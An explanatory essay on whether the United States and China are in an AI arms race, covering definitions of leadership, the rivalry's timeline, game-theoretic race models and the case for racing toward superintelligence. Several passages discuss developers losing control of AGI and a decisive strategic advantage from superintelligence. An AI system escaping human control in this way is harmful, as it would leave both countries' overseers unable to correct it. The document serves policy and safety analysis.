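# Whether the United States and China are likely to have an AI arms race, and how to judge forecasts of Chinese AI leadership

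## What an AI arms race would be, and how the rivalry began

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people would otherwise use their own judgement, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems, and American politicians and executives have for years called the relationship between the two countries a race, often an arms race. Doug Burgum, President Donald Trump's interior secretary, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings podcast, opens its discussion with his remark, and both of its guests thought the word "race" too simple. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. An "arms race" may be a contest between armies, between companies, or between laboratories trying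 to build a machine as able as a person. A country that "leads" may have the best models, or only the most papers, chips, users or weapons.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. A state that replaces old equipment, or adopts a new technology because everyone else is adopting it, is modernising, even if it has a rival in mind. The political scientist Michael Wallace quantified the difference in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) applied his figures to AI. Wallace looked for abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Military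 budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 or 25%. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but they commonly require a rapid rise above the normal level.

AI is hard to test this way because it can't be counted like battleships. Scharre cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Yet Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2021 at only about $800 million. The first figure is about six times the second, presumably because they use different definitions of AI. The request then rose to $1.8 billion for 2024, growing about 31% a year. That is well above Wallace's range, but Wallace measured total military spending, and the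 AI request is too small to affect that much. The test would therefore show an arms race if applied to the AI budget alone, but not if applied to the whole budget.

States that do not want a war may still arm against each other. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond. The familiar example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted to use the fleet to win concessions from Britain, though he did not expect it to defeat the Royal Navy. Britain, which got more than half of its calories from overseas, saw a large fleet across the North Sea as a threat. In 1906 it launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship as powerful as two or three older ones. German leaders, some of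 whom feared a surprise British attack on their fleet, ordered ships of the same type and in 1908 raised the pace to four a year. Britain responded with a programme of up to eight more. By 1914 Britain had 20 dreadnoughts and Germany had 15, and it is hard to argue that the spending had made either country safer. The security dilemma does not fully explain this race, because Germany's aims were not purely defensive, but after 1906 each government could cite the other's shipbuilding as a reason for its own.

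The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure is not harmful in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from how the rival responds. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, raised this problem for military AI when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the machines decide badly. If the United States automated its own decisions too, it would keep pace, but both sides would have less human control.

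According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms races do not reliably cause wars, but between states that are already rivals they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The paper also raises the question of whether the two sides are reacting to each other or merely modernising in parallel, which cannot be determined from spending totals alone.

### Three contests under one name

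A literal AI arms race would be a build-up of military AI that defence ministries pay for and armed forces use, such as drones that find their own targets, software that sifts intelligence or plans operations, and tools for attacking computer networks. Even this would only loosely resemble a missile race. Scharre likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with some uses in weapons and many more outside them.

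Most of the money is in commercial competition for customers and revenue. Kyle Chan notes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That is several hundred times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. Governments care about this contest because wealth eventually turns into military power. Scharre recalls that in 1790 China held roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe held 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. This shift took more than a century and did not require an arms race of any kind.

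A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different kind of race, a competition to be first to build AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Armed forces need not run the effort. Being first seems valuable because an AGI could help to design a better successor, which could design a better one still, and the process might end quickly in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers think that the owner of a superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma, since no government could safely assume that the other would hold back. Whether such a race has begun is disputed.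 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, thought that it had not, though they granted that the rhetoric was moving that way.

Politicians talk about the three as if they were one. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House said the country with the biggest AI industry would gain control of technical standards, wealth and military strength, and compared the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that the space race had a finish line, the Moon landing, whereas armies and companies keep competing indefinitely and copy each other. They are right about armies and companies, but a race to AGI could in principle have a finish line, though only if the first to arrive could stop the others from following. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts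 this is possible, because Chinese laboratories are not years behind and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. It is also unclear whether anyone would know when the line had been crossed, since people already disagree about whether today's systems count as AGI.

In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In official American statements since then, "super intelligence" can therefore mean AI of any kind, not necessarily what researchers call superintelligence.

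### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best-known chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with arbitrary numbers, have the model guess the next fragment of text across enormous quantities of writing, and adjust the numbers slightly after each guess to improve later ones. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks such as programming. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements.

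The work needs compute, data and methods. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. An international panel of experts estimates that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to a summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand of them working together at full speed would need about twelve days. This is why the supply of chips matters so much to both governments. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes a lot of compute.

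Data are the text, images, computer code and records of human feedback that the model learns from. Methods are the designs and training recipes. Good methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute, and Chinese developers have relied on them heavily. One method, the mixture of experts, activates only part of the model for each fragment of text. Another, quantisation, saves memory by storing the parameters as less precise numbers.

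Developers also choose whether to publish the trained model. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it with the right hardware. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, told Brookings that a closed model is like going to a restaurant and an open one is like getting the recipe. The comparison is a little generous to open models, because many developers publish the weights but not the training data. Most leading Chinese models are open, while most of the top American ones are closed. American companies also build on Chinese models. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

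Closed models can also be copied in part through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities without all of the original work. Arbel and Tokson report that the American developer Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale distillation by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chan considers distillation only part of the explanation for Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American developers recognise as real. Sometimes developers can match an advance just from knowing that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a model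 of the same kind four months later.

### Five ways to lead

"Leading in AI" can mean having the best model or having the most computing infrastructure. The United States is ahead on both, according to Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US*. The two go together because building a model takes computing power, but a laboratory with fewer chips can produce a better model if it finds a better method.

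Research is a third sense, and it is a weak guide to the first. By a Financial Times count, China passed the United States in 2016 in the number of AI papers among the most-cited 5%, but an American company released ChatGPT six years later.

It is hard to measure which country leads in AI use. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but download counts don't measure how many working applications use those models. A McKinsey survey cited in *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found Greater China and North America level in commercial use. *Hedged Bets* adds that when an American firm runs its business on a Chinese model, this counts in the usage figures as an American success, though it is partly China's. Chan expects faster innovation in robots and self-driving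 vehicles from China, which has the largest manufacturing industry and the strongest supply chain for robot parts.

Military use comes last, and outsiders know the least about it. They can learn from budgets what a ministry planned to buy, but little about whether soldiers trust the software or whether it works in combat. A company could have the world's best AI model while its country's armed forces hardly use it.

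There are so many measures, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among them, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns. A claim that China will "lead in AI" by a certain year is neither true nor false until its author specifies the kind of lead.

### How the rivalry began

Talk of an AI arms race began before most of the events that now seem to justify it. In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons could start one. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary who wanted more spending on AI, said there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. According to Transformer, executives at Palantir and Scale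 AI used the same argument to push for larger budgets, and both companies won defence contracts. Their interest in more spending is a reason to check their figures, though they may still be right about China.

The main dates since then are these:

- **July 2017:** China's government publishes a national plan for AI, with world leadership as its goal for 2030.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them.
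- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its app shocks Silicon Valley and Wall Street, in the words of the German broadcaster DW, by rivalling American chatbots at a fraction of the cost.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".
- **July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, the successor to its K2 models.
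- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel between their governments for AI safety.
- **November 2026:** The two presidents meet again on the 19th in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records. The mood is warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls stay open, reports Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

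## The case that rivals will race and neglect safety

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. Each may prefer that both go slowly, but if it expects the other to speed up, and would rather be reckless than come second, it speeds up too. Two heads of AI companies have described their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would have preferred that as well, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

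The second half of the argument is that the racers will neglect safety. Spending three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour delays its release by three months, and chips used for safety research cannot train the next model at the same time. Whoever skips this work gets all of the extra speed but bears only part of the danger, since a disaster would also hurt others. Most of the support for this argument comes from mathematical models. These cannot show whether the United States and China will race, but they do show what someone has to believe to expect a race.

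### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each gains by betraying the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, applies the game to two countries such as the United States and China.

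Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them will build AGI first and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. Countries that go at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration also creates a danger, such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers, and this costs both countries c. Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. A country can then expect these payoffs, with a smaller danger and a larger one:

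| What the two countries do | Expected payoff | If c is 1 | If c is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, a country that expects its rival to hold back gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers, and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than c.

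When c is 3, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a rival that holds back. Both countries are content to go slowly as long as each trusts the other to do the same. But acceleration is still the best reply to acceleration, because 3 is better than 1. Game theorists call this a coordination game. An agreement in this game needs only good evidence that the other side is holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties, because a government would cheat even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the dilemma as one of several possible games, depending on how bad losing control would be and how large the winner's advantage is.

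People who say "if we don't build it, they will" often assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Suppose building them uses up 1 unit of a country's resources and lets it take 2 units from a rival that has none. Each country should then build them, whatever the other does. Firing them has different payoffs, because the victim fires back. A government that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control should see building it as closer to firing a weapon than to stockpiling one.

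Much therefore depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both make the same estimate. If they don't, one government that doubts the danger is enough to start the race. Suppose the first government puts c at 1 and the second puts it at 3. The first accelerates whatever the second does. The second expects this and accelerates too, although by its own estimate both end up with half of what they could have had.

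Racing is always the best reply to racing in this model because a single accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that others might change. If joining the race lowered the second country's payoff by more than a further 2, that country would do better to hold back even while the first one raced.

The gap between A and B depends partly on how a country feels about its rival's progress. A simple formula for a country's payoff is U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability. A country with ψ at 0 doesn't care how capable its rival is, and one with ψ at 1 cares only about the gap between them. Suppose that racing adds 1 to a country's capability and imposes a danger of 0.3 on both countries. Racing then improves the country's own payoff by 0.7, whatever the rival does and whatever ψ is. If both race and ψ is 0.8,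 each gains 1, loses 0.8 through the rival's progress and 0.6 through the combined danger, and ends up 0.4 worse off than if neither had raced. If ψ is 0, each ends up 0.4 better off and there is no dilemma. In this formula, then, greater hostility makes a mutual race worse for both countries without changing the incentive to race.

Governments also make the choice more than once. When two players meet repeatedly, with no known last round, each can hold back as long as the other does and threaten to race for good if the other cheats. AGI complicates this threat because the game ends once someone builds it, so a cheat who has already won has little to fear. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In the example with c at 1, if fast and slow development bring equal profits before AGI arrives, the threat works only while that chance is below one half.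 A round represents the time a government needs to notice cheating and respond, so the threat is weaker when detection is slow, AGI seems close, or faster development brings large profits along the way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot dilemma between the United States and China and reaches a harsher result, in which the two sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

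### How a close race lowers safety

The RAND model has only two speeds, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer decide how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

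A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and call the difference in capability the lead. How careful can the leading team be without falling behind?

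1. If the leader wins with safety level s, the follower gets 1 − e whenever the AI works. On average that is (1 − e)s.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions. Its safety level must be just below s − lead. Winning is worth the same number to it, because that is its chance of building an AI that works.
3. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if s − lead is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is greater than lead ÷ e.
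4. A leader that wants to stay in front can choose a safety level of at most lead ÷ e, or 1 if the division gives more than 1.

This agrees with the paper, which gives the leader's safety as lead ÷ e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower then gets 0.2 by accepting defeat and slightly less than 0.2 by cutting its own safety enough to win, so it accepts defeat. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower could get just under 0.3 by winning, more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. With e at 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With e at 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

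The follower in this example never builds anything, but the possibility that it might cut corners is enough to make the leader cut them first. The result does not require much malice, since at e = 0.5 the follower still values its rival's success half as much as its own. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. By the same reasoning, such hatred would not make the leader less careful than it is at e = 1, because at that point the follower cannot win even if it takes no precautions.

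Nobody has measured the gap between American and Chinese laboratories in these units, where 1 is the advantage a team gets by abandoning all precautions. The percentages therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates.

Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

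| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but under other conditions it can lower it. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team that wins safely. As a result, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two.

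In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information, because teams that don't know they are close have less reason to cut corners. The risk is usually highest with full information, but not always. With five teams, e at 0.5 and µ at 1, it is 67% when everyone knows everything and 72% when each team knows only about itself.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply similar reasoning to states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and the formula above shows why those that discover they are close would compete more. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. These results don't make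 secrecy a good policy in general, because the models concern only knowledge of how strong a rival is. Restraint in the repeated game depends on each side knowing whether the other is keeping its word, since a violation that goes undetected can't trigger punishment. Inspectors would find it hard to provide that knowledge without also revealing how strong the rival is.

Being behind does not always make a state reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

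In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and whichever one reaches AGI is more likely to cause a disaster. Beyond a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This has some bearing on the United States and China because each has several leading laboratories, which have rivals at home as well as abroad.

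### Racing when each side can see the other slow down

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, but real developers watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than AI could advance at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike only when the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what that knowledge can make safe.

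Whether the firms race depends on how likely that disaster is. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing course alone), because a firm in the lead would gain by easing off for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels of danger, both firms may race, or both may "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

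One example falls in this middle range. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress matters twice as much to its profits as its rival's does. Racing is the only outcome at disaster rates below 0.5 per unit of time, and perpetual racing is no longer a possible outcome above 1. At a rate of 0.9, two level firms would each get 0.40 by pacing together but only 0.345 by racing. Neither can reach the better outcome alone, because a firm in front that slows down to let a determined rival catch up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.340. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

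Profits in this model follow a version of the rivalry formula above, in which a firm's own progress multiplies its profits and the rival's progress shrinks them. Counterintuitively, when the danger beyond the safety line is constant, pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger as rivalry grows, because two firms that advance side by side gain little if each one's progress nearly cancels the other's.

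Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only after some delay. When the danger is moderate, a long enough delay makes pacing unsustainable, because a side that cheats can gain a large lead before anyone responds. Pacing fails at any delay when the danger is low, and can survive any delay when the danger is high enough. Even then, the two sides could still race if each expects the other to keep going.

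Trust matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, only developing AI creates danger, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster strikes. Each firm also prefers to stop second, so it waits for proof that the other has stopped. When a firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though two rational firms would both have preferred to stop. Faster detection can at first make things worse, because firms lose less by waiting for proof. It restores early stopping only once it is fast enough.

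The United States and China do not trust each other much, and neither can see inside the other's AI laboratories. Their situation is therefore closer to the cases in the model where rivals race and neglect safety than to the cases where they don't. But the model has no scale for measuring trust, so it cannot show which outcome to expect.

### How much difference racing could make

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how racing affects the length of an AI "takeoff" and the chance of catastrophe. The takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all three, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe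 is 6%.

Only the figures for the common rule are results. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the racing laboratories behaved as they do in the scenario. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of catastrophe between 5 and 10%. These estimates concern a broader question, but the model cannot reproduce the assumed behaviour when the chance of catastrophe from racing is below about 12%.

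The players are also companies, not states. A government could in principle impose a common rule on three laboratories in its own country, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China.

The common rule is close to a halt, with laboratories putting 0.06% of their compute into improving their models, compared with 50% when they race. One reason is that Gan counts only what the laboratories stand to gain at the end of the takeoff. This leaves out customers' use of AI in the meantime, as well as medicines and other benefits that the rule would delay by years. A rule that accounted for these would presumably allow more speed, and the gap between 18 and 69 months would narrow.

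Other results depend less on the target. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and the laboratory gives up its chance of leading. In its simplest form, the structural argument is that a side that holds back alone sacrifices a lot and adds little safety.

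In all of these models, the players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by having 338 participants play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

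The two researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would make fewer unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. But the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The experiment also left out the shared disaster on which the theory depends, since unsafe players endangered only themselves. Still, it suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness even when a simple calculation of their own risk gives them reason not to.

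### What happens when an assumption fails

Without a prize for being first, most of the pressure to race disappears. In the RAND model, if A equals B, accelerating gains nothing, and any danger makes holding back the better choice against a rival that also holds back. In Armstrong's model, if e is 0, even a narrow leader can take every precaution. In Gan's, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12% when speed no longer helps a laboratory win the market. It stays above 6% because each of the three laboratories still ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. When Gan removes that neglect first, the contest for the prize accounts for less of the extra risk, 65% on average and 44% in the case with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

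Critics most often attack the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. Abraham and colleagues accept that the second country to reach AGI might even do better than the first, since it can learn from the other's work. DeepSeek's four-month pursuit of OpenAI's o1 is a small example of how that might happen. But two governments that both wrongly expect a decisive advantage will race just as hard as if it were real. The stakes are probably also higher between countries than between companies, because an American laboratory that loses to another American laboratory is still governed by the same laws and protected by the same army.

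The trade-off between safety and speed is harder to assess. If precautions didn't slow teams down, every team in Armstrong's model would take all of them, and the danger also shrinks when precautions slow teams relatively little. For two fully informed teams with e at 1, raising µ from 2 to 10 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to about 10%. Some safety work pays for itself, since a model that ignores instructions or leaks customers' data is a bad product. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) still gives a reason to expect the trade-off to get worse. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing does, but checking the result takes human time, so the temptation to use unchecked systems grows.

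When safety becomes easier to achieve, developers also offset part of the gain by going faster. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, racing laboratories put the other 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. The White House Accord of September 2026 commits companies to safety audits but sets no speed limit, so it leaves the incentive to go faster in place. Slowing down helps, however, only if people use the time to learn about safety. In a version of the model without such learning, delay only prolongs the exposure to danger, and laboratories would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

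Both countries may race despite the danger because a catastrophe would hurt each of them even if it held back. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in Armstrong's model every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster. If the danger in the RAND example instead fell only on the country that accelerated, then with c at 3, a country facing a racing rival would get 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. It would hold back, so mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Some AI accidents might harm only the country that accelerated, such as a military system that fails on its own side, but losing control of a superintelligence would harm both.

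If the danger is small or absent, racing can be the right choice. With c at 0 in the RAND example, two racing countries each expect 6, the same as two that hold back, while a country that holds back alone expects only 4. Fudenberg and Koh's low-danger firms are right to race for a similar reason, since pacing would leave them worse off. Someone who thinks that developers can keep advanced AI under control, and that the prize is large, can accept the whole argument about incentives and conclude that the United States should speed up.

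## The case for racing to stay ahead of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States should reach superintelligence first. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI and thought controlling it would be hard but probably feasible. He thought those who had it would have "complete dominance over those who don't" and that, because China was still in contention, "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

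Others soon made similar arguments. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He said this might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites these phrases as the kind of talk that gives Beijing good reason to worry. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Amodei sounded more reluctant about racing in the January 2026 exchange with Hassabis about a pause. By then some people thought the race had already begun. According to a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), two barely controlled races are under way, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

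The Trump administration has been less reluctant. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", and in September 2026 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements are about AI in general, and policy has not always matched them. Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want a harder line and complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice.

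The full case for racing rests on five claims: AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, China would use that advantage badly, China would not stop if the United States did, the United States can keep a lead, and it would use part of that lead to make AI safe. Someone can accept several of these claims and still reject the conclusion.

### Whether AGI would give a decisive advantage

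The argument for a decisive advantage starts with AI that does AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. A rival that spent that year at the old pace would fall a further nine years behind.

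Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage that might follow. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the leader subdue a rival without disabling its nuclear deterrent, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys the rival's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, for instance by locating every submarine or stopping every missile.

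In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence through either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect missile defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the whole attack, and the defender could add decoys. A missile defence would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably. It also wouldn't stop bombs that arrive by other routes, such as smuggled devices or Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia seems to be developing partly in response to American missile defences.

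If its nuclear deterrent survives, a country can fall far behind and still protect itself. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before the bomb to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid more by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI would make a country much stronger, but strength matters less in conflicts between nuclear powers.

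Rendall and colleagues reply that humans who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. But Fearon argues that if AGI might do anything that physics allows, including controlling leaders' minds, there is no defence to plan. Racing to get it first would also make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust their own government with it.

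Fearon's argument doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim. He grants that a country could gain a lot on the battlefield, at least for a while, if it alone could root out every intrusion in its own networks and disable its rival's command systems. Better targeting could also help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. These are good reasons to stay ahead in military AI. But they justify much less risk than the prospect of world domination would, and they don't require being first to AGI regardless of the consequences.

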